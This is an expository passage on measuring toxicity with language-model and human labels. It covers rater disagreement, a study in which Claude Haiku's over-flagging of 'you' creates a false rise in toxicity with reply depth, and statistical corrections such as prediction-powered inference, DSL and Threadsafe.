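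A single value of $\beta$ for all comments is also unrealistic. At $\beta = 0.4$, it implies that 40% of people would accept "toxic" for a comment that nobody voted toxic. A single value also means that response sets add no information about each comment beyond the votes. The comments stay in the same order, so a platform could get the same decisions by lowering its vote-share threshold to the figure in the table's first row. Response sets are worth collecting mainly because the true value of $\beta$ probably varies between comments. Two comments may each get 30% toxic votes, one because its wording is ambiguous and the other because a minority is firmly offended. Only the first would have many people who accept both answers.

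There is better evidence about how judges break ties. Guerdan and colleagues gave the models both kinds of question and estimated each model's $\beta$, which varied between models on the same task and between tasks. They had only forced-choice answers from people. Balagopalan and colleagues' study of forum rules suggests that people often give the benefit of the doubt when judging, which would make their $\beta$ greater than zero, but the study doesn't provide a value for it.

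A developer can measure $\beta$ instead of assuming it. In the extended study, Guerdan and colleagues tried collecting 200 extra paired ratings, in which the same rater gives both a forced choice and a response set. They used these to estimate how the two kinds of answer relate, and report that this worked well in their setting, although they again assumed that the relationship was the same for every item. Asking for response sets from the start would avoid the conversion. This needs no extra queries to the judge, and it may be easier for raters on yes-or-no questions, because they no longer have to choose between two answers they accept. With many options, it may take them longer.

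The judges in these experiments are now old, so the rankings aren't useful for choosing a model today. The argument about forced choice still applies to newer models, because a developer who has only forced choices can't tell whether a judge, however capable, disagrees with people about a comment or just breaks ties differently.

### Ranking classifiers with a judge's labels

A judge that agrees poorly with people may still be useful for comparing classifiers. In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (Piot, Otero and colleagues, 2025), three small language models labeled posts as hate speech or not. The posts came from two English datasets, HateXplain and Measuring Hate Speech, and a Spanish one, DETESTS. Three people had labeled each post. The table shows Cohen's kappa between each model and the human majority, while the figure for human raters is the average kappa between one person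 and the consensus of the others.

| Labeler | DETESTS | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human rater | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Majority of the three models | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Two of the models did little better than chance. A majority vote did worse than Mistral Nemo alone, because the two weaker models could outvote it.

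The setup probably lowered these figures. Piot and colleagues used compressed versions of the models, gave them no definition of hate speech, and allowed only a one-word answer. In HateXplain they counted posts labeled "offensive" as not hate speech, but the prompt didn't mention this distinction. They also measured cross-rater reliability, which compares two groups of raters while allowing for disagreement within each group, and the models still differed from people.

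Even so, Piot and colleagues found that scoring hate-speech classifiers against the models' labels ranked them in a similar order to scoring them against human labels. They suggest using the models' labels to compare classifiers, but not to replace human raters.

This is possible because random errors in test labels narrow the gap between two classifiers without reversing their order, as in the worked example. If a judge matches gold on only 60% of posts, its labels are useless for filtering, but if its errors are random, classifiers that match gold on 90% and 80% of posts will match the judge's labels on 58% and 56%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 2, so the developer needs about 25 times as many posts to detect it reliably. The datasets here had between 9,000 and 20,000 posts.

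Real judges' errors are rarely so evenly spread. If a judge flags more than half of all harmless posts, a classifier can raise its score by flagging more of them too. A judge may also make the same mistakes as one of the classifiers, most obviously if that classifier was trained on the judge's labels. The judge would then count those mistakes as correct and mark down a classifier that avoided them. A developer can check for this by having people label a sample of the posts on which the leading classifiers disagree, since only those posts affect which classifier is more accurate.

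## Measuring toxicity in online conversations with automated labels

Uneven errors can also mislead a researcher who compares comments instead of classifiers, as in the earlier example of a false rise in toxicity in long threads. Yue and Vance (2026) found in *"You" Is Not Toxic* that language models make such errors. In one of their comparisons, labels from the model that agreed better with the gold standard showed toxicity rising when it was falling.

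The question was whether comments become more toxic as people keep replying to each other. Earlier studies had found that toxic conversations have deeper reply threads and that longer conversations are more toxic. Most of those studies measured toxicity with Perspective, which closes at the end of 2026, so researchers will probably use language models for future measurements.

### Toxicity and reply depth

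Yue and Vance used 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments, in about 271,000 reply threads. A comment that starts a thread has depth 0, a reply to it has depth 1, and each further level of reply adds 1. Yue and Vance fitted a straight line to the labels to see how the share of toxic comments changes with depth. If 8% of comments were toxic at depth 0, 9% at depth 1 and 10% at depth 2, the trend would be +1 percentage point per level.

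A comment's gold label was "toxic" if at least half of its raters found it toxic. Most comments had four raters, who saw each comment without the one it replied to. By these labels, 7.6% of comments were toxic, and that share fell slightly, by 0.12 points per level.

The automated labelers were seven language models and seven smaller classifiers. The language models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, plus five open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. To save money, the researchers ran most of the language models only on a sample of 60,668 comments from 5% of the articles.

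Language models differ in how readily they call a comment toxic. Haiku called 22% of comments toxic, about three times the crowd's rate. To compare the models fairly, Yue and Vance ranked the comments by each model's scores and flagged only as many as the crowd had called toxic. The scores were toxicity ratings from 0 to 100 for the Claude models, and the probability that the model would answer "toxic" for the others.

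### Better agreement and a worse trend

On the 5% sample, Haiku's labels had a kappa of 0.31 with the gold labels, compared with 0.26 for Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. But toxicity rose by 0.23 points per level under Haiku's labels, while it fell by 0.22 under Gemma's and by 0.16 under the crowd's. A researcher who chose the model with the higher kappa would have reported a trend in the wrong direction.

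The table shows the error in each model's trend, meaning its trend minus the crowd's.

| Model | Kappa with gold | Error in trend (points per level) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.33 | +0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.31 | +0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.30 | +0.26 |
| Granite 3.1 | 0.30 | +0.18 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.24 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.21 | +0.19 |

The two models with the best agreement had the largest errors. Seven models are too few to establish a general rule, and the pattern depends mostly on the two Claude models. But the errors themselves are unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for Haiku's error runs from +0.21 to +0.54, while Gemma's includes zero.

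Haiku's error was larger when the researchers used its own answers about which comments were toxic. Across all 1.25 million comments, these labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 points per level of reply, or 4.7 points over five levels, whereas the crowd's labels showed a fall of 0.6 points over the same five levels. Yue and Vance also drew samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments, as a typical study might. In 70% to 100% of these samples, Haiku's labels led to a different conclusion from the crowd's, usually because they showed a significant rise where the crowd's labels showed no significant trend.

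### The word "you"

Haiku shows a milder form of the bias in the worked example, where a rater treated every "you" as an attack. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a second-person word such as "you" or "your", and 51% of those with four or more. The corresponding rates for a single human rater, judged against the majority of the other raters, were 6% and 10%.

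This creates a false trend because people address each other more often as a thread gets deeper. Among harmless comments, 23% contain a second-person word at the start of a thread, compared with 61% at depth 6 or more. When Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, Haiku's false flags no longer rose with depth.

Comments that address someone might also be ruder in other ways, so the researchers tested whether the word "you" itself matters. They replaced "you" with "they" or "them" in all 24,116 second-person comments in the sample and had Haiku label both versions. Haiku labeled "You're lecturing a fence post" toxic, but not "They're lecturing a fence post". The replacement removed two-thirds of the error in Haiku's trend, and all of it when the researchers compared comments only within the same thread. For Sonnet, it removed 73% of the error overall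 and 83% within threads.

Some of the rewritten comments were ungrammatical, which might have affected the labels, so the researchers had Sonnet paraphrase a smaller set of comments twice, once keeping "you" and once using the third person. Among harmless replies at depth 2 or more, Haiku flagged 27% of the versions with "you" and 18% of the third-person versions. Changing "they" to "you" in other harmless replies raised its flag rate from 10% to 15%.

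No people rated the rewritten comments, and an insult may be less toxic when it isn't aimed at the reader. The models might also have detected rudeness that the crowd missed. But the effect of second-person words on Haiku's labels was just as strong on comments in which no rater had reported toxicity, an insult or anything similar. Haiku flagged 8% of these comments when they had no second-person words and 43% when they had four or more. Another group of raters, who had seen the comment being replied to, also found no rise in toxicity with depth.

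When it flagged the same share of comments as the crowd, Gemma also flagged harmless comments with four or more second-person words 3.6 times as often as those with none. Its toxicity trend was still nearly right because its other false flags became less common deeper in the conversation, which offset the false flags linked to "you". In conversations where the two kinds of error didn't cancel out, Gemma could also produce a false trend.

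Haiku also flagged comments containing "you" too often on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, even when given each dataset's own definition of abuse, hate speech or personal attacks. The effect there was 3 to 8 percentage points, compared with 17 on news comments, and was usually too small to outweigh Haiku's other errors. Detoxify, an open classifier used as a stand-in for Perspective, showed an almost flat trend on news comments. The false rise is therefore more of a concern for future studies that use language models than for past ones that used Perspective.

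### Prompts that improved agreement

Adding eight labeled examples to Haiku's prompt raised its kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but also increased the error in its trend by 0.29 points per level. This is cleaner evidence than the comparison with Gemma, because the model and the comments stayed the same.

Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself increased the error by 0.26 points, and letting it reason at length before answering increased it by 0.83. Showing it the comment being replied to also made the trend among replies less accurate. When Haiku was shown both comments, rewriting "you" in them removed only a quarter of the error among replies where at least one comment contained the word. With more context, Haiku seems to also react to other features of an argument between two people.

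### How errors create a trend

Yue and Vance show exactly how a labeler's errors change a trend. Let $x_i$ be a comment's depth and $\bar{x}$ the average depth. The slope of the fitted line is a weighted sum of the labels, counting 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless, with weights

$$w_i = \frac{x_i - \bar{x}}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2}$$

A toxic label on a deep comment pushes the trend up, and one on a shallow comment pushes it down.

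Suppose the labeler catches a share $t$ of toxic comments and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones. If the trend in the gold labels is $L$, the measured trend is

$$(t-f)\,L + S_f + S_t$$

$S_f$ is the part of the trend that comes from false flags being more common at some depths than at others. $S_t$ is the part that comes from the labeler catching a larger share of toxic comments at some depths than at others. If the labeler's error rates are the same at every depth, both terms are zero on average. The measured trend is then smaller than the true one but has the same direction, as long as the labeler flags toxic comments more often than harmless ones.

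The formula holds because the weights add up to zero. The weights of the toxic comments sum to $L$, so those of the harmless comments sum to $-L$. Flagging every toxic comment at the average rate $t$ contributes $tL$, and flagging every harmless one at the average rate $f$ contributes $-fL$. The terms $S_t$ and $S_f$ account for departures from those averages.

For Haiku's own answers, $t$ is 0.65 and $f$ is 0.19. The true trend of −0.12 therefore shrinks to about −0.06. The false flags add 0.94 and the uneven catches add 0.04, which gives the measured rise of 0.93 after rounding.

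This can reverse the ranking of two labelers. Suppose each depth from 0 to 6 has the same number of comments, 10% of them toxic, and both labelers catch 80% of the toxic ones. The first labeler wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments at depth 0, rising by one percentage point with each level. The second wrongly flags 12% at every depth.

| | Gold | First labeler | Second labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
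| Toxic at depth 0 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| Toxic at depth 3 | 10.0% | 15.2% | 18.8% |
| Toxic at depth 6 | 10.0% | 17.9% | 18.8% |
| Trend per level | 0 | +0.9 points | 0 |
| Kappa with gold | – | 0.58 | 0.49 |

The first labeler, which Yue and Vance use as their example, makes fewer mistakes at every depth and agrees better with the gold standard, but its labels show a rise in toxicity that doesn't exist. The second labeler overestimates how common toxicity is, but its labels show the correct trend.

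A standard correction makes this problem worse. Researchers can estimate $t$ and $f$ from a sample and divide the measured trend by $t-f$, which restores a trend that errors have shrunk. But the division also enlarges $S_f$ and $S_t$. With Haiku's labels, it increases a false rise from 0.93 to 2.02.

Researchers can check for the problem by measuring how a labeler's flags trend with depth among comments that people consider harmless. If the labeler's errors are unrelated to depth, this trend should be flat. It was +1.02 points per level for Haiku and +0.01 for a single human rater.

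### What a kappa of 0.9 allows

Because kappa doesn't depend on where in a thread the mistakes fall, Yue and Vance could prove how far off the trend can be at a given kappa.

A labeler that flags as many of the 1.25 million comments as the crowd does and has a kappa of 0.9 matches the gold labels on 98.6% of comments. It misses about 8,800 of the 95,000 toxic comments and wrongly flags the same number of harmless ones. The trend is highest, at +1.65 points per level, when all the misses are on the shallowest toxic comments and all the false flags are on the deepest harmless ones. With the reverse arrangement, it is −1.30. Moving the mistakes one at a time changes the trend in tiny steps, so practically every value in between is also possible with the same kappa.

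At a kappa of 0.5, the range is −3.02 to +7.12. Conversely, a researcher who has Haiku's flags and knows how many are right and wrong, but not which ones, can conclude only that the crowd's trend lies between −3.57 and +8.81.

These are worst cases, and real labelers' errors aren't arranged to do the most damage. Among the language models and classifiers, those with a higher kappa tended to have smaller errors in the depth trend on six of the seven sets of comments tested. Labelers with a kappa of at least 0.6 sometimes got the size of the trend wrong, but they never produced a significant trend where the gold labels showed none or showed the opposite trend.

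Every language model also had a lower kappa on the news comments than a single human rater (0.43), so a researcher who required human-level agreement would have rejected them all. Agreement helped rule out poor labelers, but was much less useful for choosing between models or prompts whose kappas differed by a few hundredths.

### Correcting the trend with human labels

A researcher can still use an inaccurate labeler if people label a random sample of the same comments. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general method that combines the automated estimate for the whole dataset with a correction from the sample.

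With Haiku, for example, the researcher starts with a rise of 0.93 points per level. In the sample, she measures how the difference between the labels (human minus Haiku) changes with depth. On average, this difference falls by 1.05 points per level, so her corrected estimate is $0.93 - 1.05 = -0.12$. The estimate will vary somewhat from sample to sample, and the confidence interval accounts for that. The method needs no assumption about why the labeler makes mistakes.

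However, it can be less precise than using the human labels alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) shows that the basic method loses precision in estimating an average when the variance of the automated labels is more than twice their covariance with the human ones. Haiku's own answers meet this condition, with a variance of 0.173 and a covariance of 0.033. If a researcher used them to estimate what share of comments are toxic, her confidence interval would be about 60% wider than with the human sample alone, because Haiku's many false flags add more noise than information.

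*PPI++* (2023) solves this by adding a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar{H}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\left(\bar{A}_{\text{all}} - \bar{A}_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is the average human label and $\bar{A}$ is the average automated label. A weight of 0 ignores the automated labels, and a weight of 1 gives the basic method. For Haiku, the best weight would be about 0.19. Even with 1.25 million automated labels, this would make the interval only about 4% narrower than with human labels alone.

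Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, proposed for social science, first tries to improve the predictions. It trains a model on the human-labeled sample to predict the human label from the automated label and other information about the text. It then gives every comment a corrected value:

$$\tilde{Y} = g + \frac{R}{\pi}(Y - g)$$

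In this formula, $g$ is the prediction, $Y$ is the human label, and $\pi$ is the probability that the comment enters the sample. $R$ is 1 if the comment enters the sample and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model gives a harmless comment a 30% chance of being toxic, and each comment has a one in ten chance of being sampled. The comment's value stays at 0.3 if it isn't sampled and becomes $0.3 + (0 - 0.3)/0.1 = -2.7$ if it is. The average over many possible samples is $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times (-2.7) = 0$, which is the correct label. A worse prediction would give the same average, but the values would vary more. This correction works only because the researcher chose the sampling probability and therefore knows it. She couldn't make it if she picked comments that looked interesting.

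Egami and colleagues show why researchers need a correction even with accurate labels. In one simulation, automated labels were right 90% of the time, but the 95% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested their correction, DSL, on a toxicity dataset where a language model labeled just 57% of texts correctly. The share of toxic texts estimated directly from the model's labels was off by 35 percentage points. With 100 human labels, DSL removed this bias, but the model's labels added little, since DSL's typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone.

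### Which comments people should label

Yue and Vance developed a method called Threadsafe, which saves human effort by choosing comments more carefully. Some labels affect the trend much more than others. A comment at the average depth hardly affects it, and neither does one whose label the researcher can already predict. The basic rule is to sample each comment with a probability proportional to

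$$|w_i|\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

where $w_i$ is its weight in the trend and $p_i$ is its predicted probability of being toxic. A comment four levels from the average depth with a 50% chance of being toxic is about seven times as likely to enter the sample as one that is one level away with a 10% chance.

Threadsafe spends a tenth of the budget on a first sample and trains a model to predict human labels. It spends the rest on four more rounds, retraining the model before each. In every round, it draws part of the sample at random, in case the model is confidently wrong about some kind of comment. Dividing each correction by the sampling probability, as in DSL, prevents the uneven sampling from biasing the result.

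The researchers tested the methods on datasets that already had all their human labels, which they hid and let each method request in part. The tests covered several trends, including how toxicity changes with thread length. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true value when the methods used 250 human labels, and how the interval widths compared when they used 1,000 to 8,000.

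| Method | Sampling | Intervals containing the true value | Worst case | Threadsafe's interval width relative to this method's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | Uniform | 89% | 55% | 0.63 |
| DSL | Uniform | 93% | 79% | 0.75 |
| Threadsafe | Weighted | 95% | 92% | 1 |

PPI++ and DSL did worst on trends involving thread length. Those trends depend heavily on comments in short threads, and a small uniform sample may include very few of them. Threadsafe's advantage over PPI++ was smaller for the depth trend, where its intervals were 0.72 times as wide. DSL also allows unequal sampling probabilities, so a researcher could use much of Threadsafe's sampling with DSL. Threadsafe's developers ran the comparison and used some of the same datasets to choose its settings, but Threadsafe did equally well with four classifiers not used in its development.

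With 1,000 human labels, the typical margin of error for the depth trend on Civil Comments was 0.54 points per level. The crowd's trend is −0.12, so that margin is small enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93. With 8,000 labels the margin was 0.16, still too wide to distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no change.

### The target of the correction

All three methods correct the automated labels toward whatever the human labels measure, which here is a crowd's majority opinion. If the crowd consistently misses some kind of insult, the corrected trend will leave it out too. Chew and Williams (2026) make this point about such corrections in general in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*. For subjective tasks, they define the target as the label a chosen procedure would assign, not as an objective truth.

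They also extend DSL to projects where experts review only some of the human labels. The method uses the experts' decisions to correct the other human labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the automated ones. This makes the experts' standard the target instead of the crowd's. In tests that included comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, the extension reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert-reviewed labels alone, provided the other human labels carried useful information.

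The choice of procedure can change a finding considerably. In one part of Civil Comments, the original raters called 7.2% of replies toxic, while raters who could see the preceding comment called 1.2% toxic. The number of raters matters too. When Yue and Vance used the majority label from all of a comment's raters, replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as replies to other comments. With one randomly chosen rater per comment, the figure was 1.63, because individual raters' disagreements weaken the association. Two researchers could therefore apply the same correction properly to the same comments and report quite different figures for how far toxicity spreads from one comment to the next.

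## What a test score against majority labels conceals

Developers usually sum up a toxicity classifier with one score, measured against majority labels on comments it hasn't seen. Those labels leave out the dissenting votes, so the score can be nearly perfect even if many people would object to the classifier's decisions.

### Right every time and wrong for 40% of raters

Suppose 60% of raters would call each comment in a test set toxic. With a large panel, every majority label is "toxic", so a program that always outputs "toxic" scores 100%, even though 40% of raters would disagree with it on every comment.

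The program also appears to outperform people. On average, a single rater matches the majority label only 60% of the time. Two raters match each other $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time, while the program matches a randomly chosen rater 60% of the time. The program scores higher without reading the comments because it always gives the majority label, which individual raters sometimes don't.

With smaller panels, the comparison depends on whether the human being scored is on the panel. If five raters vote on each comment, the majority label is "toxic" about 68% of the time, so the program scores 68%. A sixth person would score about 54%, but one of the original five would score about 70%, because her vote helps decide the majority. The program scores higher than a new rater and lower than a panel member, even though both people judge comments in the same way.

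In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three people labeled each text, and individual language models generally agreed more closely with the majority label than with individual people. A majority vote removes many slips and unusual opinions, so it is easier to predict than one person's vote. A model that matches the majority more often than a typical rater does may be good at predicting majority opinion, but its score doesn't show that it understands toxicity better than the rater does.

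### Separating changes of mind from lasting disagreement

Testers could instead compare a classifier with every individual vote. But some votes are mistakes that the rater herself would take back, and a classifier shouldn't lose credit for disagreeing with those. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, proposed a statistical way to remove such votes. They wanted to score classifiers against each rater's primary label, the answer she would give most often if she judged the same comment many times without remembering her earlier answers.

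They began with 100,696 labels from Civil Comments in which raters had judged a comment they had already seen. Let $f$ be the chance that a rater gives an answer other than her usual one. Her two answers differ if exactly one of them is unusual, so the share of repeated answers that differ is

$$r = 2f(1-f), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad f = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

Gordon and colleagues could not estimate $f$ for each rater because few had judged any comment often enough, so they pooled comments with similar vote splits. On comments with 55% to 60% "toxic" votes, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which implies that $f$ is about 18%.

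The next step corrects the vote share. If $p^*$ is the share of raters whose usual answer is "toxic", the share who actually vote "toxic" is

$$p = (1-f)\,p^* + f\,(1-p^*), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p^* = \frac{p-f}{1-2f}$$

The correction raises the budget comment's share of "toxic" votes from 60% to about 65%. Raters who contradict themselves make opinion look more evenly split than it is, but here most of the disagreement remains after the correction. If fewer raters dissent than chance inconsistency alone would produce, the formula gives a negative share of dissenters. Gordon and colleagues then set that share to zero, which treats all the dissent on that comment as inconsistency.

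Finally, they drew ten labels per comment from the corrected shares and used these as the test set. A classifier that calls the budget comment toxic is right on about 65% of that comment's labels. Any ordinary performance measure works on this test set.

### How far the scores fell

Published toxicity classifiers had reached an AUC of about 0.95 against majority labels. An ideal classifier, one that always gave the majority's answer, would score perfectly against those labels. Gordon and colleagues calculated how it would score against individual annotators. The table shows its results on five tasks, first against all the votes and then after the correction.

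| Task | Measure | All votes | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | AUC | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in images (CIFAR-10H) | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meaning of an ambiguous word | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |

In a test of a real toxicity classifier, the AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726. The classifier is old, but the limit on its score comes from disagreement among the raters, so a better classifier trained today could not remove it.

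The toxicity figure uses a different measure from the others, so it is not directly comparable with them. Judging by the other reported scores, the ideal classifier would be about 90% accurate on toxicity, much the same as on the images, because most comments are plainly harmless. The disagreement is concentrated among the comments that a filter might need to remove. If a platform removed exactly the comments that most raters found toxic, about 23% of individual opinions on those comments would be that they were fine, and half of all the "toxic" opinions in the dataset would be about comments that it left up.

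The ceiling of 0.73 also applies only to classifiers that answer yes or no. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks comments, with ties counting half. Suppose half the comments each offend 40% of people and the rest offend nobody. A classifier that gives the majority's answer calls every comment harmless, so its AUC against individual opinions is 0.5. A classifier that scores each comment by the share of people it offends has an AUC of 0.81 against the same opinions. Part of the fall from 0.95 may therefore come from reducing the ideal classifier's output to yes or no.

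Gordon and colleagues checked their correction on 2,662 cases in which a rater had judged the same comment at least three times. They took the rater's most frequent answer as her lasting opinion, then applied the correction to a test set with only one answer from each rater. The correction moved the ideal classifier's accuracy only 27% of the way toward the value based on lasting opinions, and its AUC only 36% of the way.

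Many datasets have no repeated answers. For these, Gordon and colleagues estimated $f$ from how often a model like those used to recommend films failed to predict a rater's votes from those of similar raters. On the toxicity data, this method raised the ceiling from 0.73 to 0.81. The ceiling therefore depends a good deal on how testers estimate inconsistency.

Repeated answers also can't reveal every kind of error. A rater who misreads the instructions the same way each time will look like someone with a firm opinion. A rater who changes her answer may find both reasonable, as Guerdan and colleagues later emphasized. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives a classifier no credit for an answer that a rater would accept but chooses less often.

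### When raters see the model's answers first

A test score can also rise because the model influenced the test labels. Some projects save effort by having people review a model's suggestions instead of labeling from scratch. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect in a preregistered experiment with 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations. The task was to identify themes in community conversations, such as reasons for getting vaccinated against Covid-19.

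In the main part of the experiment, five people labeled each of 200 excerpts, choosing from 20 themes. One set of annotators worked alone. Others saw suggestions from GPT-4 as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the screen. Schroeder and colleagues then compared the majority labels under each condition with GPT-4's suggestions.

| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
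|---|---|---|
| Suggested themes that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Suggested themes that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain text) |

GPT-4's F1 rose by 0.32 even though its labels were the same in both columns. When annotators saw suggestions from Llama 3.1, that model's F1 rose by a similar amount, from 0.44 to 0.79. Seeing suggestions did not save annotators any time, though they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

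The suggestions would also have changed a researcher's findings. The theme "basing decisions on data" appeared in 4 excerpts when people worked alone and in 19 when they saw the plain-text suggestions. That moved it from the least common personal reason for getting vaccinated to a tie for second most common.

Some of the adopted labels may have been improvements, since annotators can easily overlook a theme on a list of 20, but the experiment had no independent standard to check this. The greater agreement among the annotators is not evidence of better labels, because all five had seen the same suggestions. Suggestions might affect a toxicity rater less, since she has only one question to answer. Developers can avoid the problem by having people label the test set before seeing any model's answers, as Hakimi and colleagues did with the TikTok comments.

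### Distance from the vote shares

If the votes are independent of the model, testers can compare its probabilities with the share of raters who chose each label. One measure is cross-entropy, which classifiers are often trained to minimize. But one overconfident prediction can dominate the result. Suppose one of three raters calls a comment toxic. The penalty is 0.64 if the model predicts a one-third probability of toxicity, 1.54 if it predicts 1%, and infinite if it predicts zero.

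This is a practical problem when a language model gives its prediction as a vote count. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, a study of sexism in Arabic YouTube comments, asked models how many of three raters would call a comment sexist. If the model answers "none" and one rater did, the testers have to replace zero with some small number, and their choice of number determines the penalty. They therefore used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares for both labels. If a share $s$ of raters vote "sexist" and the model predicts $\hat{s}$, it is

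$$|s-\hat{s}| + |(1-s)-(1-\hat{s})| = 2\,|s-\hat{s}|$$

The distance between a classifier's output and the raters' votes runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 when the classifier predicts the opposite of a unanimous vote. With three raters, a classifier that only answers yes or no has a distance of at least two-thirds on every comment the raters disagree on.

The Manhattan distance also has a flaw when panels are small. Suppose 20% of people would call a comment toxic and three of them vote. About half the time, nobody on the panel votes "toxic". A classifier that correctly predicts 20% has an average distance of 0.41, while one that predicts zero has an average distance of 0.40. The classifier that ignores the minority therefore scores slightly better. Both distances are far from zero because the votes of three people vary so much by chance.

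A series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements has also moved away from cross-entropy. The first, in 2021, used six datasets, and only the one on humor was clearly subjective. In 2023 the organizers turned to misogyny, hate speech and offensive language, and scored entries by cross-entropy and by F1 against majority labels. The third competition (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*) dropped both measures and covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another.

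For tasks with rating scales, such as sarcasm scored from 1 to 6, the organizers used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far a prediction has to move along the scale to match the votes. If every rater gives a 1, a prediction of 2 has a distance of one and a prediction of 6 has a distance of five, whereas the Manhattan distance would be the same for both.

Scoring against vote shares can change which system wins. Bazaid and Zubiaga report that in EXIST 2023, a competition on detecting sexism in tweets, the team that ranked first against majority labels ranked 14th to 16th against vote shares. The majority-label ranking is therefore unreliable for a developer who wants to estimate how many users will object.

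A classifier can predict the raters' vote shares exactly and still make decisions that some of them disagree with. The raters split 60/40 on the budget comment, and a platform has to either remove it or leave it up, so at least 40% of them will disagree with the decision. This is why Gordon and colleagues scored the decision itself.

### Errors rater by rater

Vote shares also don't show whether the same people always dissent. In the opening example, the 40% who reject each "toxic" label might be a fixed group or different people each time. Scoring predictions against each rater's own labels can reveal the difference. If $a$ raters judge a comment, rater $k$'s label is $t_k$ and the prediction for her is $p_k$, the error rate on that comment is

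$$\frac{1}{a}\sum_{k=1}^{a}|t_k-p_k|$$

with 1 for "toxic" and 0 for "not toxic". A program that always answers "toxic" has an error rate of 40% in both cases. If the dissenters are a fixed group, a classifier that learns who they are can reduce its error rate to zero. If different people dissent at random each time, no classifier can do better than 40%.

Individual raters' labels are difficult to predict. On the irony dataset in the 2025 competition, which had 506 raters, the best system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always predicting the most frequent label. Only the winning team did significantly better than that baseline, although most teams beat the corresponding baseline for vote shares. The organizers suggest that the large number of raters made the task hard.

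The three systems that ranked highest overall predicted individual votes first, then derived the vote shares from them. For the winning system, examples of a rater's earlier labels were far more useful than her demographic details. Every rater in the test also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't measure how well a system would predict a new user's reaction.

An average over all raters can also hide poor results for some of them, so testers may calculate accuracy separately for each group:

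$$\text{accuracy}_g = \frac{\text{labels from group } g \text{ that match the prediction}}{\text{all labels from group } g}$$

If the 40% in the opening example are a fixed group, the program that always answers "toxic" is 100% accurate for everyone else and 0% accurate for them.

Balayn and Bozzon (2019), in *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference*, scored toxicity classifiers this way before Gordon and colleagues' paper. They used Wikipedia comments with ten ratings each and grouped the raters by how often they disagreed with the majority. A classifier trained on majority labels was least accurate for the raters who disagreed most often. That is partly unavoidable, because a classifier that always predicts the majority label will be wrong on 30% of the labels from someone who disagrees with the majority 30% of the time. Giving a second classifier information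 about the raters reduced the difference in accuracy between groups but didn't eliminate it.

With raters grouped by age, gender and education instead, the second classifier was the more uneven of the two. The choice of groups therefore affects which classifier looks fairer. Small groups also give unreliable results. Of the roughly 3,500 raters, 1,862 were between 18 and 30, but only 30 were over 60.

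### Similar scores and opposite mistakes

Bazaid and Zubiaga show how much a majority-label score can leave out even when two models perform about equally well. They collected 6,731 comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labeled all the comments in that dialect and disagreed on 34% of them.

Raters' inconsistency explains only part of this disagreement. When raters saw a comment a second time, they repeated their earlier label 93.4% of the time. By Gordon and colleagues' formula, this means about 3.4% of their labels differ from their usual answer. If the three raters otherwise agreed on everything, these slips would split them on only about 10% of comments. This estimate is based on 96 repeated comments, but it is far below the 34% on which they actually split.

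On the test comments from all three dialects, GPT-5.6 Terra scored a macro-F1 of 0.799 against majority labels, and AraBERT, a much smaller model trained on the Arabic data, scored 0.771. Whether this difference was statistically significant depended on how the researchers combined repeated runs. Across the test sets, GPT-5.6 Terra and the two small Arabic models were wrong on 30% to 45% of contested comments and 9% to 23% of unanimous ones. With three raters per comment, a randomly chosen rater disagrees with the majority label on a third of the contested comments, so many of the models' errors there match a rater's opinion.

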